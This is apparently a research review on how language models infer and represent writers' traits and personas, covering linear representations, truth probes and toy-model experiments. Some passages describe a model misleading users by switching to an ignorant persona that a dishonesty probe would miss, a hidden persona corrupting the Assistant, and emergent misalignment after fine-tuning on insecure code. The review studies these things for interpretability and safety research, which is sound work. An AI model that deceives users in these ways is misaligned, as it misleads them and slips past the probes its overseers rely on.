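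The router view lies between them. In this view, the model acquires a simple mechanism for choosing which persona to use, and the mechanism can serve a goal that no persona has. Suppose a model can simulate Alice, whose knowledge ends in 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge ends in 2020. Developers train it to deny knowing what happened at the 2024 Olympics. The model could learn to simulate an Alice who lies, or it could switch to Bob, who honestly doesn't know, whenever the Olympics come up. Either way the user is misled, but a probe for dishonesty might not detect this when the model simulates Bob.

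Other human-like figures may also exist between the model and the Assistant. On the actor view, another persona plays the Assistant and may distort the part for its own reasons. On the author view, the model simulates a whole story, whose plot may require the helpful assistant to become corrupt in the final act. The Assistant would not be planning this, just as Martin does not plan for his wife to find out, so a developer who measured only the character variables would miss it.

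An experiment by Marks and colleagues challenges the idea that a post-trained model merely predicts text. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a message from a user who was tossing a coin to choose Claude's task. Heads meant working out the chance of rolling a seven with two dice, and tails meant writing a program to help poison a city's water supply. The message stopped just before the result, and the model continued it with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Across 50 versions with different tasks and with heads and tails swapped, the model systematically favoured the result that led to the task Claude prefers, while its base model typically gave each result a probability of about 50%.

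The coin is fair and the words belong to the user, so the Assistant's preferences should not affect either. Each view can explain the result. The model may have taken on the Assistant's preferences, as a shoggoth might, or it may have learned to expect stories that turn out as the Assistant prefers, or the Assistant's traits may affect everything the model writes, which fits the operating system view. As evidence against a strong shoggoth, when Claude Opus 4.6 was given a request for a poem about cats without the usual dialogue format, it treated the request as part of a computer file and wrote the rest of the file, much as a base model would. The coin result still suggests that post-training can cause a character's wishes to affect how the model writes the events around that character.

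### Why simulation does not imply compact variables

Everything so far could be true of a model with no compact variables. Shanahan and colleagues state that they take no position on whether a model explicitly represents its characters. A model could store 1,000 characters separately, each with its own way of continuing a text, and share nothing between them. As it reads, it would keep a probability for each character and update it by Bayes' rule. This model would infer authors, play any character it stores, and satisfy all four statements of the persona selection model, but it would have no variable for honesty or malice.

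Such a model would even show emergent misalignment. Suppose it has 1,000 characters, all equally likely at first, and 100 of them slip security holes into code. Of these, 60 also threaten people, compared with 18 of the other 900. Before fine-tuning, the chance that the model plays a character who threatens people is 7.8%. Fine-tuning on insecure code removes the other 900 characters, and the chance rises to 60%. The two traits are correlated across the characters, but no single quantity inside the model represents what they have in common. Broad changes in behaviour after narrow training are therefore weak evidence of compact character variables unless researchers also examine the model's internals.

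A consistent author may still not have a compact description. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) defines a persona as the characteristics that persist across one speaker's documents, such as traits, values and style. The same person may write formally at work and casually to friends, but persona and situation together predict what they do. The rule linking situation to behavior could be simple or a long list of habits.

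The imagined model would fail on writers absent from its training data. Just 20 traits, each present or absent, give more than a million possible characters. Storing each character separately would take vast capacity and would not let the model predict new combinations of traits, whereas representing the 20 traits and sharing them across characters would. Most writers are new to the model, so breaking characters into reusable parts helps it predict their text. How it does so depends on the smoothing that Andreas mentions, because generalising from known writers to unknown ones requires treating some of them as alike.

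Those parts might not be trait axes. Shanahan and colleagues suggest that the training text supplies a stock of archetypes, such as the rejected lover and the AI that turns on humanity. A model could blend a few hundred archetypes without any variable that means the same thing in all of them. To rule this out, researchers have to find an internal change that alters a trait in one kind of character, then check that it alters the same trait in very different kinds.

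There is some evidence that models use some of the same features to represent different characters. Marks and colleagues cite experiments on features in a model's activations that respond to sycophantic or secretive people in ordinary text. Strengthening these features makes the Assistant sycophantic or secretive too. *Whether, Not Which* (2026) found that probes for emotion worked equally well on base models and their instruction-tuned versions, so the information was there before post-training.

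But these findings may overstate how much the Assistant reuses features from pretraining, because Marks and colleagues warn that inherited features may simply be easier to interpret. Other work has found some features that exist only after post-training, including ones related to refusals, although they made up under 1% of the total in one setting. That percentage counts only features the method could detect, so it can't rule out this bias. Danilov and colleagues also found a core of Assistant features missing from story characters, which is another reason to doubt that the model builds the Assistant entirely from shared parts.

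Shared traits may also be numerous, since a few variables can replace 20 traits only if those traits are strongly correlated. Marks and colleagues mention a direction for "evil" that breaks down into finer features for psychological manipulation, insults and conspiracy theories. One variable could drive all three features, or the direction could just be the average of three separate ones. Steering along the direction would produce a convincing villain in either case, so to tell these apart, an experimenter would have to change one feature alone and see whether the others change too.

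## Why an inferred trait might be stored as a direction

Two mathematical theories suggest why training might lead a model to store what it infers about a writer as directions, although the reward for prediction does not itself determine the form of storage. Neither theory implies that a few directions are enough to describe a person, which depends on how traits combine.

### Three versions of the hypothesis

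The linear representation hypothesis bundles together three claims about a trait. Let h be the residual stream at one token and one layer.

- The trait is linearly readable if some fixed weights w and constant b make w · h + b a good estimate of it, usually of its log odds. A probe tests this.
- The trait is linearly changeable if adding a fixed vector to h makes the model continue the text as though the trait had changed and nothing else had. Steering tests this.
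- The trait is one-dimensional if changing it, and nothing else about the text, always moves h along the same line.

A trait can satisfy one of these and fail another. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024) reports that GPT-2 and Mistral 7B arrange the days of the week in a circle. The day is readable by a probe, because a straight line can separate any one point on the circle from the other six, but it is not one-dimensional, because no single line runs through all seven. The medical errors described earlier were readable but not changeable, since a probe could detect them but steering could not correct them.

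A persona vector is weak evidence that a trait is one-dimensional, because it is computed by subtracting one average activation from another, and this always produces a single vector, however many dimensions the trait occupies.

### A model of text with on-off concepts

In *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models*, Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues (2024) treat each concept as a binary variable. The text so far determines the values of some variables and leaves others open. For example, "The ruler of a kingdom is a" determines that the next word refers to royalty, but not whether it is "king" or "queen". The next word then determines all the remaining values. Concepts may depend on one another, so the value of one can change the probabilities for another.

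To apply this to authors, we can replace gender with honesty and royalty with the topic of the page. Suppose that only four words can come next:

| | Honest writer | Dishonest writer |
|---|---|---|
| Vaccine page | safe | toxic |
| Tax page | taxable | exempt |

The opening "The vaccine is" settles the topic but leaves honesty open. "A truthful adviser calls it" does the reverse.

The model computes a vector f(text) from the text and stores a vector g(word) for each word. It turns them into probabilities with a softmax, the last step of nearly every language model:

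p(word | text) = exp(f(text) · g(word)) / Σ exp(f(text) · g(other word))

The sum runs over all the words in the vocabulary. It is the same for every word, so it cancels when we divide one word's probability by another's:

ln [p(safe | text) / p(toxic | text)] = f(text) · [g(safe) − g(toxic)]

The difference between the two word vectors therefore determines how the model turns a text into odds of honesty. Honesty is one-dimensional in the word vectors if g(taxable) − g(exempt) points in the same direction as g(safe) − g(toxic).

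### Why matching odds make the differences parallel

Suppose that 90% of writers are honest on both topics. After any text that doesn't show whether its writer is honest, the honest word is nine times as likely as its dishonest partner. Since ln 9 is about 2.2, both differences have a dot product of about 2.2 with f(text) for every such text. Two vectors that have the same dot product with every vector in a space have the same component within that space, so the two differences are parallel there. Jiang and colleagues prove this for any number of concepts. Their theorem does not cover directions outside that space, which only texts that show whether the writer is honest can reach.

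The theorem's condition is strict. It requires the model to keep the ratio between the probabilities of "taxable" and "exempt" at nine to one even on a vaccine page, where neither word has any chance of coming next and so the training data do not determine a ratio.

The condition also fails if honesty depends on the topic. If only 60% of tax writers are honest, the log odds of honesty are 2.2 on vaccine pages and 0.4 on tax pages. In an appendix, the researchers prove a weaker result for this case, that the differences lie in a subspace of at most 2ⁿ dimensions, where n is the number of other concepts directly linked to the one in question. Here n is 1, so honesty needs at most two dimensions. But in the earlier example of twenty behaviours that all correlate with one another, n is 19 and the limit is 524,288 dimensions, which is too high to be useful because a residual stream has far fewer.

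### Why gradient descent might align them anyway

Jiang and colleagues found directions in their simulations even when they generated the dependencies between concepts at random. They therefore looked for a second cause in gradient descent, the procedure that repeatedly adjusts a model's weights to reduce its loss.

If a text settles that the writer is honest, "toxic" and "exempt" should have zero probability. A softmax never reaches zero, so training keeps pushing the vectors further in the direction that lowers these probabilities. Write Δ for the difference between an honest word and its dishonest partner. A simplified version of the loss for each pair is:

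exp(−Δ · f(honest)) + exp(Δ · f(dishonest))

This part of the prediction task is a classification task. Reducing the loss requires the honest text to be on the positive side of Δ and the dishonest text to be on the negative side. An earlier theorem shows that gradient descent on this kind of loss turns Δ toward the direction that separates the two texts by the widest margin. The Δ for each pair of words has to separate the same two texts, so every Δ ends up pointing the same way.

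This can happen quickly. Let f(honest) be (1, 0) and f(dishonest) be (0, 1). Suppose Δ starts at (1, 1) for the vaccine words and (−1, −1) for the tax words, so their cosine similarity is −1. Training time is the number of steps multiplied by the step size, which is very small. At time 1, the two values of Δ are (1.31, −0.31) and (0.31, −1.31), with a similarity of 0.45. By time 10, the similarity is above 0.99.

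The proof holds the text vectors constant. If training also changes them, and all the vectors start out equally long and perpendicular to one another, the differences between word vectors also line up with f(honest) − f(dishonest). This would help explain why a direction found by comparing texts can change which words a model writes.

In simulations with three to seven concepts, the average similarity was at least 0.97, both between word differences and between text differences. When the researchers used twelve concepts and left some combinations out of the training data, as real text surely does, it fell to 0.90 between word differences and to 0.55 between text differences, the latter perhaps because the models needed more training. The drop for text differences matters here because a model has to infer an author's traits from the text.

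### Where author traits break the assumptions

Honesty varies by degree and correlates with other traits, and a single word seldom shows whether a writer is honest. In the earlier example, a dishonest writer still states truths 30% of the time, and an honest writer makes false claims 5% of the time. Even given the writer's type, a model would assign some probability to both true and false claims.

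The gradient-descent argument relies on the loss always falling as the vectors get longer, which no longer happens here. The log odds of a true claim are −0.85 if the writer is certainly dishonest and 2.94 if the writer is certainly honest, so the dot product that produces them must stay between those values. Once the dot product is right, lengthening the vectors to increase it does not lower the loss.

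Uncertainty about the writer's honesty can also bend the text vector's path. The best prediction averages the probabilities for honest and dishonest writers, but the dot products in a softmax correspond to logarithms of probabilities, and the logarithm of an average generally differs from the average of the logarithms. If the writer could do three or more things next, such as state a truth, state a falsehood or insult someone, the text vector will generally follow a curve as the probability that the writer is honest rises from 0 to 1. The curve might be nearly straight in practice, but the theory does not guarantee this.

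### Representing a belief about the writer

Liu, Gong and colleagues (2025), in *I Predict Therefore I Am*, drop the assumption that words reveal concepts exactly. They allow concepts with any finite number of values, so honesty could have ten levels, and any pattern of dependence between them. Their main result is:

f(text) ≈ A · [log p(z | text) for every z] + b

Here z is one complete combination of concept values, such as an honest, unkind writer on a tax page. The list in brackets has an entry for every combination. The matrix A and the vector b are the same for all texts. If the result holds, the model's final vector is a linear readout of its beliefs about the hidden concepts.

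The proof starts from the log probability of the next word, which Bayes' rule splits into three terms: one that depends on p(z | text), one that is constant for that word, and a remainder. Subtracting one word's equation from another's removes the softmax's denominator. Repeating this for enough different words gives linear equations that determine f(text).

The approximation works only if the remainder is small. This requires that the text and the next word together nearly determine the concepts, that different words indicate similar combinations of concepts, and that swapping one next word for another barely changes the resulting belief. Together, these conditions almost require the text to determine the concepts before the next word is known.

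The result is simple for a single trait with two values, such as honest or dishonest. Adding the same amount to both log probabilities doesn't change A's output, so only the difference between them matters. The text vector is therefore a fixed vector multiplied by the log odds of honesty, plus a constant vector. Each piece of evidence would move the text vector along a line, by a distance proportional to the change in log odds.

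The false-claims example, however, violates the conditions, because each additional false claim shifts the odds by the same factor no matter how long the text already is. As evidence of honesty builds up, the formula makes the log odds of a true claim grow without limit, whereas the correct value levels off at 2.94. But real models predict tokens rather than whole claims, and most single tokens reveal little about whether their author is honest. The approximation may be good for those tokens and poor for the ones that complete a claim.

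Liu and colleagues also prove that probing and steering should work if the text nearly settles every concept. The model's representations of two texts that differ only in one two-valued concept then differ along one direction, and a linear classifier can separate them. They tested this using 27 concepts in LLaMA-2 and Pythia models. The weights of each concept's classifier lined up much more closely with that concept's direction than with the directions for the other 26. But these concepts came from pairs of words, and writing two pages that differ only in the author's honesty would be much harder. Their theorem, like that of Jiang and colleagues, also covers only the final layer, while researchers find many linear representations in middle layers.

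### Counting dimensions

A model could represent everything linearly and still have no compact variables. For example, the imagined model with 1,000 separate characters needs 999 numbers to represent its belief about who is writing, one fewer than the number of characters because the probabilities sum to one. A probe could read each of those numbers. In general, a belief over K unrelated types of writer needs K − 1 numbers.

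Suppose instead that each type is a combination of m two-valued traits. There are 2ᵐ types, so an arbitrary belief over them takes 2ᵐ − 1 numbers to specify. If the traits are independent given the text, the probability of any type is the product of the probabilities of its traits, so m numbers are enough. For 20 traits, the count falls from 1,048,575 to 20.

In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) tested whether training finds the smaller description. They ran five hidden random processes side by side and merged their outputs into a single token, so nothing in the data showed that there were five. Tracking the joint state would take 242 dimensions, while tracking the processes separately would take 10 in total. In a small transformer, 11 dimensions captured 95% of the variation in the residual stream, compared with the 135 expected for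 a joint representation. Wider models gave similar results, even though they had plenty of room for all 242 dimensions.

Traits that are independent across the population can still become linked once the model has read some text. Suppose that 10% of writers are dishonest and, independently, 10% are ignorant. Honest, informed writers make false claims 5% of the time, and everyone else makes them 70% of the time. After one false claim, the writer has a 40% chance of being dishonest and the same chance of being ignorant. The chance of both is only 4%, compared with 16% if the traits were still independent, because either trait is enough to explain the false claim. Learning that the writer is ignorant would lower the chance of dishonesty from 40% to 10%. A model that kept only the two separate probabilities would lose this link between the traits.

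Shai and colleagues created a similar problem by randomly replacing some tokens, which linked the model's beliefs about the five processes. The transformers still settled on about 10 dimensions within a few hundred training steps, even though this made their predictions worse. When the noise was high, the transformers later added dimensions and recovered the lost accuracy. This suggests that transformers tend to separate traits early in training, and that longer training can partly undo this. It is unclear how far this carries over from five artificial processes to human character.

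A model that separates the traits still needs one number for each. It could use fewer if correlated traits shared directions, but the theories give little assurance that they will. In simulations by Jiang and colleagues, concepts tended to get nearly perpendicular directions even when they depended on one another, provided the model had enough dimensions. But among the directions that Geng and colleagues extracted from Qwen, those for correlated traits tended to be similar. We would therefore have to measure trained models to find out whether kindness and honesty share a direction.

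### Graded traits and the space between points

Some language models represent the days of the week in a circle, which shows that some concepts need more than one dimension. There is no reason to expect a circle for honesty, but honesty has many intermediate values, and a model may not use every point on a line that researchers draw through its activations.

In *Spokes, not a Ring*, Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) tested the points between days of the week in three base models. They moved the representation of a day steadily around the circle at an early layer of Llama-3.1-8B. The output changed little near each day and quickly between days, as though the model had seven separate states. When a sentence expressed uncertainty between two days, its representation stayed lined up with one of them but moved toward the centre of the circle, by 21–27% when the days were equally likely.

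The positions between days on the circle did not encode time of day either. The researchers had the model complete sentences such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around". Moving the model's representation of "Wednesday" halfway toward the next or previous day changed the predicted time by less than 0.02 hours, but an equally large move off the circle changed it by one to two hours.

A model might represent uncertainty about honesty in the same way, as a shorter distance along the honesty direction. But that single number could not distinguish a writer the text shows to be moderately honest from one about whom it gives little evidence. Both might be equally likely to make a false claim next, but such a claim should change the model's estimate much more for the second writer. A graded trait may therefore need at least two numbers, one for the estimate and one for its certainty. Weekdays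 are an imperfect comparison because there are only seven of them, and the researchers left continuous concepts such as colour for later work.

### Concepts that are too rare

The theory of on-off concepts predicts a direction for every concept, but trained models represent some relations much more linearly than others. In *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025) studied factual relations such as the one between a country and its capital. For each relation, they fitted a linear map from the model's representation of the subject to its representation of the answer. They used the map to edit the subject's representation, for example to make the model answer that Miles Davis played the guitar, and measured how often such edits worked.

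The success rate rose with how often the subject and answer appeared together in the training data (correlation 0.82). It was nearly perfect once the average pair had appeared about 1,000 times for OLMo-7B, 2,000 for GPT-J and 4,000 for the smaller OLMo-1B. This held both early in training and at the end.

A model can also answer correctly without representing the fact linearly. OLMo-7B correctly named the constellation of a star 84% of the time, but editing through the linear map worked only 44% of the time. Stars and their constellations had appeared together only about 21 times on average in the pretraining data.

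If traits follow the same pattern, common ones such as rudeness might have clean directions, while rarer ones might not, even when the model can imitate them well. This is still a guess, because a direction for honesty is a different kind of object from a map from countries to capitals, and displays of honesty are harder to count than mentions of Paris. Merullo and colleagues also acknowledge that frequency might make linear structure easier for researchers to find.

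### Directions that change their meaning

A probe or steering vector is reliable only if its direction represents the same thing throughout a text. This may not hold. Experiments with small models suggest that a truth direction can form simply because true statements tend to appear near other true statements, so whether a model represents a statement as true may depend on the statements around it.

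In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) fitted a probe to separate true from false answers to yes-or-no questions in Gemma 3 27B, a post-trained model. When a prompt declared that it was opposite day and gave two examples, the probe's output reversed. They then fitted a new probe that worked with and without this prompt. When they replayed a conversation in which an AI praises the spiritual power of chakras and eventually describes itself as a god, the new probe also reversed on questions related to that conversation, classifying false answers as true. It still worked on basic science questions.

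The researchers suggest that the model was playing a role. If so, the direction records what the current speaker would assert, and its meaning stays the same when the speaker changes. Two further results support this. When the model read a debate between two AIs about whether they were conscious, the probe's output swung back and forth as the speaker changed. After science fiction stories clearly presented as fiction, the output changed much less.

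This explanation saves the direction, but it suggests that the speaker's truthfulness is less compact than a single variable. After the chakra conversation, the model answered none of the chakra questions correctly, down from 78%, yet it still answered 95% of the general factual questions correctly. One truthfulness setting for the whole character should have lowered both scores. The model seems to have changed what the character believed about particular subjects. (A sincere believer in chakras is mistaken rather than dishonest, so the conversation may not have tested honesty at all.)

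Steering along the same direction also sometimes had opposite effects at different points in a conversation. Lampinen and colleagues steered at different tokens from the ones they had probed, so this result does not show whether the probed directions control the answers. They also tested only a small number of conversations. The reversals were somewhat weaker in a 12-billion-parameter version of the model and nearly absent in a 4-billion-parameter version, so a direction that keeps its meaning in a small model may not keep it in a larger one.

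## Experiments with small models trained on artificial writers

When a model is trained on ordinary web text, it is hard to tell whether it has inferred a writer's honesty or something that goes along with it, such as a formal style, because nobody knows how honest each writer was. Some researchers avoid this problem by inventing a population of writers, deciding how each one behaves, and training a small model on text they generate for those writers. They know the hidden variable behind every document, so they can check whether the model has learned it.

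An experiment like this can show that training a small model to predict data with a certain structure is enough to produce a certain kind of variable, but not that a large model trained on human text has the same variable or computes it the same way.

### An encyclopedia with three kinds of author

In an early demonstration, Andreas trained a small LSTM (an older kind of network that reads text one token at a time) on 10,000 generated articles from an imaginary encyclopedia whose authors disagree. A-type authors believe one set of propositions, B-type authors believe another, and O-type authors believe everything in both, even where the two conflict. Each article has a single author and lists ten propositions that author believes. The three types are equally common, and no article names its author.

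The network learned to write as one author at a time. Of the articles it generated, 31% were consistent with an A-type author, 33% with a B-type author, and the rest only with an O-type author. A linear probe on the network's activations at the fifth token identified the author's type with 98% accuracy. If each token is one proposition, and the two sets of propositions are equally large and don't overlap, no reader could do better, because an O-type author has a 1 in 16 chance of drawing the first five propositions from the same set. Those five propositions would then be indistinguishable from an A-type or B-type author's.

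Andreas also started the network from its average internal state for A-type articles. It then wrote A-type articles 89% of the time, so the article type it had inferred affected what it wrote.

This was the origin of the idea more than a test of compactness. With only three types of author, two numbers are enough to express any belief about who is writing. A-type authors also share only a list of beliefs, so knowing an author's type would not help the network predict the author's views on a new subject.

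### Truthful writers with and without a shared persona

Joshi and colleagues proposed that a model can learn a general truthfulness variable, one that carries over to new subjects, only if truthful writers resemble one another. They tested this in an artificial arithmetic setting.

Every equation in this world starts with a token that names the agent who wrote it. Each operator has two readings. One operator might mean either addition or subtraction, so applying it to 3 and 2 gives either 5 or 1. The researchers picked one reading of each operator at random and called it true. An agent who is truthful about an operator uses the true reading at least 80% of the time, and an agent who is untruthful about it does so at most 20%.

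In the main test, agents A, B and C wrote equations with all four operators, while agents D to G used only three. Agent G was truthful about all three and agent D about none. The researchers then had a small transformer complete equations in which agents D to G used the fourth operator.

The model's answers depended on the other agents in the training data. In one version of the data, A and B were truthful about every operator and C about none, so an agent's record on three operators was good evidence about the fourth. The model gave true answers for G and false answers for D. In the other version, A, B and C were each truthful about only two operators, with little overlap. The model then gave false answers for G, because the agent whose record most resembled G's was untruthful about the fourth operator.

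G had the same record both times, but truthfulness about one operator went with truthfulness about the others in only one case. This directly supports the idea that a shared variable depends on how behaviours occur together in the training text.

The researchers also trained probes on half of the operators to predict whether the model was about to answer truthfully, then tested them on the other half. The probes worked better when the truthful agents were truthful about everything. However, the experiment had only four agents, and each equation named its agent, so a probe could have succeeded just by recognising the two truthful names.

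The model seems to have worked out both the true answer and the false answer, then used the persona to choose between them. Before the model answered, probes could read both answers from its last layer, whichever agent was writing, with an accuracy of 92% to 100% for the true answer and 79% to 96% for the false one. Control probes for the answer to a different operator never exceeded 48%. If the model works this way, the persona variable can be small even when the knowledge it selects from is large.

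The same mechanism might explain the TruthfulQA experiment described earlier, in which truthful training raised Alpaca's rate of truthful answers to unrelated questions from 39% to 74%. Joshi and colleagues ran several controls:

- Training on the same number of ordinary questions from two other collections, TriviaQA and MS MARCO, left the rate at 24% and 38%. Practice at answering questions therefore does not explain the gain.
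- Truthfulness also improved on whole categories of question that the researchers had left out of training.
- Training on 20% of the questions worked as well as training on 80%, which suggests that the model was selecting a way of answering that it already had.

An automatic judge produced these scores. When the researchers rated the answers themselves, the gain was smaller, from 32% to 58%. They also found that a probe could predict from the question alone whether Alpaca's answer would be truthful, but only with an F1 score of about 0.65. They suspect the probe detected the question's style or a false assumption in it.

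### Whether prediction favours the truth

"True" is only a label in the arithmetic world, because the researchers could have swapped the true and false readings of every operator without changing what the model had to learn. Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, tested whether prediction favours answers that really are correct. Each mathematical problem appeared twice in the training data, once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. Krestnikov added up the probability a model gave to the correct solution and to every wrong solution the data generator could have produced. A model that only reproduced the frequencies in its training data would give the correct solution 50% of this total.

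When the errors were random, a model with 86 million parameters gave the correct solution 59% of the time. When a single false rule produced all the errors of a given type, the figure was 49%, and it stayed within about one percentage point of 50% in models with up to 3 billion parameters. The exception was a false rule that corrupted only the first multiplication in a problem, where models slightly favored the correct solution. Training a model to predict text therefore does little to make it favor the truth over a consistent falsehood.

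A model can still learn a truthfulness variable from such text, but the variable need not track truth itself. The model could treat a community that consistently defends a false theory as one more group of writers who agree with each other.

### Belief states

The authors in these experiments have fixed types. A character in a story may change from one sentence to the next, and a model then has to keep revising its estimate. *Transformers represent belief state geometry in their residual stream* examines this using processes that move between hidden states as they write. A belief state is a list of probabilities, one for each hidden state the process might be in. After each token, Bayes' rule gives the new list:

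new belief in state j ∝ Σ_i (old belief in state i) · p(token, move to j | state i)

The paper illustrates this with a process that writes 0, then 1, then a random digit, and repeats. Suppose a reader arrives at an unknown point and sees a 1. It has a 2/3 chance of being the fixed 1, in which case the random digit comes next, and a 1/3 chance of being the random digit, in which case a 0 comes next. If the next digit is also a 1, the second 1 must be the random digit, and the reader knows exactly where the process is.

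If the next digit is a 0 instead, the digit after it is equally likely to be 0 or 1. That was also the right prediction before the reader had seen any digits, but the reader now knows that the random digit cannot come next. The belief state therefore contains more than the prediction for the next token, and a model that discarded the extra information would predict later tokens less accurately.

The main experiment used a process with three hidden states and three tokens. A belief about three states is a point in a triangle, with certainty at the corners. Plotting the correct belief after every possible sequence of tokens produces a fractal, a pattern that repeats at ever smaller scales, because the same three update rules, one per token, apply to every earlier belief. The researchers trained a transformer on these sequences and used linear regression to find the plane in its 64-dimensional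 residual stream that best matched the correct beliefs. The activations formed the same fractal when projected onto that plane.

The researchers tested whether a regression with 64 inputs was flexible enough to draw any shape. When they shuffled the beliefs so that each was paired with the wrong sequence, the picture collapsed to a point at the centre of the triangle. A regression fitted to 20% of the sequences also worked on the other 80%, and the fractal appeared only gradually during training.

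In a second process, many different beliefs led to the same next-token prediction. The distances between the transformer's representations closely matched the distances between the correct beliefs (R² = 0.95), and matched the differences between next-token predictions much less well (R² = 0.31). The researchers recovered the full arrangement of beliefs only by combining the activations from all the layers, so a probe on one layer could miss a belief that the model represents.

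A later transformer, with weights set by hand, predicts the second process perfectly without a linear representation of the beliefs, so the task did not require one. The linear form in the trained model must therefore come from how training finds a solution.

### A hidden variable in ordinary-looking text

These processes use two or three tokens, which is very far from English. Jerpelea (2026), in *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, came closer by generating training text with Gemma-2-2B, a base language model. At every token, Jerpelea steered Gemma along one of eight unrelated directions. The directions were arranged in a ring, and the active one lasted about 20 tokens on average before switching to one of its two neighbours. Jerpelea then trained a new transformer with 110 million parameters on about 102 million tokens of this text.

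A linear probe on the new model identified the active direction 58% of the time, compared with 12.5% for guessing. An ideal reader who knew the switching rules and could consult the steered writer would be right 76% of the time. The probe also explained about half of the variation in the ideal reader's beliefs (R² = 0.49). A probe on a model trained on text in which the direction switched to any of the other seven at random did nearly as well on the same documents (R² = 0.41), so most of the result comes from recognising each direction's effect on the text, and only a little from learning the order in which the directions occur. Jerpelea did not test whether the model used this information to generate text.

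Directions next to each other on the ring came to have more similar average activations in the new model, even though the original steering directions were orthogonal. Features that often occur near each other in text may therefore come to have similar representations.

In one version of Shai and colleagues' experiment, each of the five hidden processes depended on the ones before it in a chain, so their hidden states were correlated. The transformer still represented them as separate parts. This differs from Jerpelea's result but does not contradict it, because Jerpelea's eight directions were alternative values of one variable, while Shai and colleagues had five variables at once. Kindness and honesty are also separate variables, so Shai and colleagues' result is the better guide to them. It suggests that a correlation between two traits is not always enough to make a model merge them.

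### The reward for tracking truth

*Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) gives the most detailed account of how a truth direction might form. It starts from the "Truth Co-occurrence Hypothesis" that true statements tend to appear near other true statements and false ones near other false ones.

They looked for this pattern in 2,913 news articles in which annotators had labelled each mention of an event. About 2.1% of the mentions with a definite label were "certain-false". If these were scattered at random, both mentions would be certain-false in 0.044% of pairs. Among pairs from the same article, the figure was 0.09%, about twice as high. The share of certain-false mentions also varied 23% more between articles than chance would produce.

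This is weak support for a claim about writers. These labels record whether an article presents an event as having happened, so if a reporter correctly writes that two companies did not merge, the merger counts as certain-false. The count shows that denials cluster together, which need not mean that liars write whole articles. The effect is also small, since with these figures, knowing the label of one mention gives only about 0.0003 bits of information about the label of another in the same article.

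The artificial data make the link much stronger. Each sequence contains a subject, an attribute, a second subject and a second attribute, such as "France Paris Italy Rome". With probability ρ, both attributes are correct. Otherwise, the generator picks both at random from K possibilities. A single hidden bit therefore determines whether the whole sequence is reliable.

Suppose a model has memorised all the correct attributes. If it also knows the hidden bit, it predicts the second attribute perfectly in reliable sequences and has a loss of log K in the others, for an average of (1 − ρ) log K. If it ignores the bit, it has to give the correct attribute a probability of about ρ every time and spread the rest over the other attributes. When K is large, this raises its average loss by:

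H₂(ρ) = −ρ log₂ ρ − (1 − ρ) log₂(1 − ρ)

| Share of reliable sequences (ρ) | Saving from knowing the hidden bit |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 bit |
| 0.8 | 0.72 bits |
| 0.99 | 0.08 bits |
| 1 | 0 |

The model can get almost all of this saving without being given the bit, because a wrong first attribute proves that the sequence is unreliable, and a right one means that it is almost certainly reliable.

### How the truth direction works

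To see how a model might compute the hidden bit, Ravfogel and colleagues trained a transformer simple enough that they could interpret its weights. Its one layer averaged information from all the tokens so far, and each subject and attribute had its own slot in the residual stream.

When this model reads "France", it adds to the slot that predicts "Paris" and subtracts from the slot for "France". When it reads "Paris", it does the opposite. These changes cancel out after "France Paris", but after "France Rome" they leave uncancelled values in four slots. The residual stream vector is therefore longer after a false pair than after a true one.

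Normalisation then divides the residual stream by its length. Transformers routinely do this to keep their internal values in a manageable range, but here it also turns a difference in length into a difference along a direction. Suppose each change has size 1, and that averaging over two tokens halves it. The residual stream also contains a 1 for the current token and a 1 for its position. Its length is therefore √2 after a true pair and √3 after a false one, which leaves four extra values of ½. Normalisation changes the position slot from 1 to 0.71 in the first case and to 0.58 in the second, so a probe on this slot alone can separate every true pair from every false one.

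Without normalisation, no linear probe could separate true pairs from false ones. Take the true pairs "France Paris" and "Italy Rome" and the false pairs "France Rome" and "Italy Paris". Before normalisation, each token makes its own fixed contribution to the residual stream. Both sets contain the same tokens, so the vectors for the two true pairs have the same sum as the vectors for the two false pairs. Any linear score therefore has the same total for both sets, so it can't place both true pairs above a threshold and both false pairs below it.

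Normalisation also lets the model use the information. The signal for the next attribute is in the same vector, so dividing by a greater length weakens it. As a result, after a false pair the model is less confident in the answer it has memorised for the second subject, which is the behaviour that is rewarded.

Mohammadpour and Franke (2026), in *Small transformers track Bayesian evidence for latent common causes*, found that normalisation plays a related role in a different task. They trained 45 tiny transformers on three artificial topics that shared no tokens. In each topic, a hidden cause with two possible values influenced two visible effects, much as a writer's honesty influences two claims. The models used the same direction for the cause in all three topics. Position along this direction showed which value the evidence favoured but not how strongly, since it was the same after two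 agreeing effects as after one. The final normalisation accounted for most of the difference in strength, because the residual stream vector was shorter after two effects and was therefore scaled up more.

Mohammadpour and Franke then pushed the residual stream along this direction. The model's predictions for the cause and for the effect still to come shifted together, in the proportion that Bayes' rule requires. In one topic, the model could predict the cause from both effects without having been trained to, though with too little confidence. This is good evidence that a small transformer can share one belief direction across unrelated topics. But the cause often appeared as a token in this task, whereas a web page rarely states how honest its writer is. Mohammadpour and Franke also say that their results do not transfer directly to large models.

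### Memorisation first, truth later

A model cannot detect that "France Rome" is wrong until it has learned that the answer is "Paris". Ravfogel and colleagues therefore expected memorisation to come first, and it did when they trained a one-layer transformer on 512 subjects, with ρ set at 0.99 and nothing fixed in advance. Within about 1,000 batches, the model had memorised the correct attributes, and it predicted them with near certainty even in unreliable sequences. The truth direction appeared abruptly after about 7,500 batches, and at about the same time the model became less confident after false pairs. By then it had been trained on about a million sequences, of which only about 10,000 were unreliable.

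As in the simpler model, probes worked only after normalisation. The direction took longer to appear when unreliable sequences were rarer, but it still appeared when only one sequence in a thousand was unreliable.

The theory predicts that a truth direction should form even when every sequence is reliable (ρ = 1). One formed in the simplest model but not in the fully trained transformer, probably because the simplest model has to average over all the tokens, while the full one can learn which tokens to attend to. If every sequence is reliable, the first pair doesn't help predict the second attribute, so the full model learns not to attend to it and never compares the first subject with its attribute. Ravfogel and colleagues show that training shifts attention away from the first pair, but their analysis does not explain why the truth direction still forms when ρ is slightly below 1.

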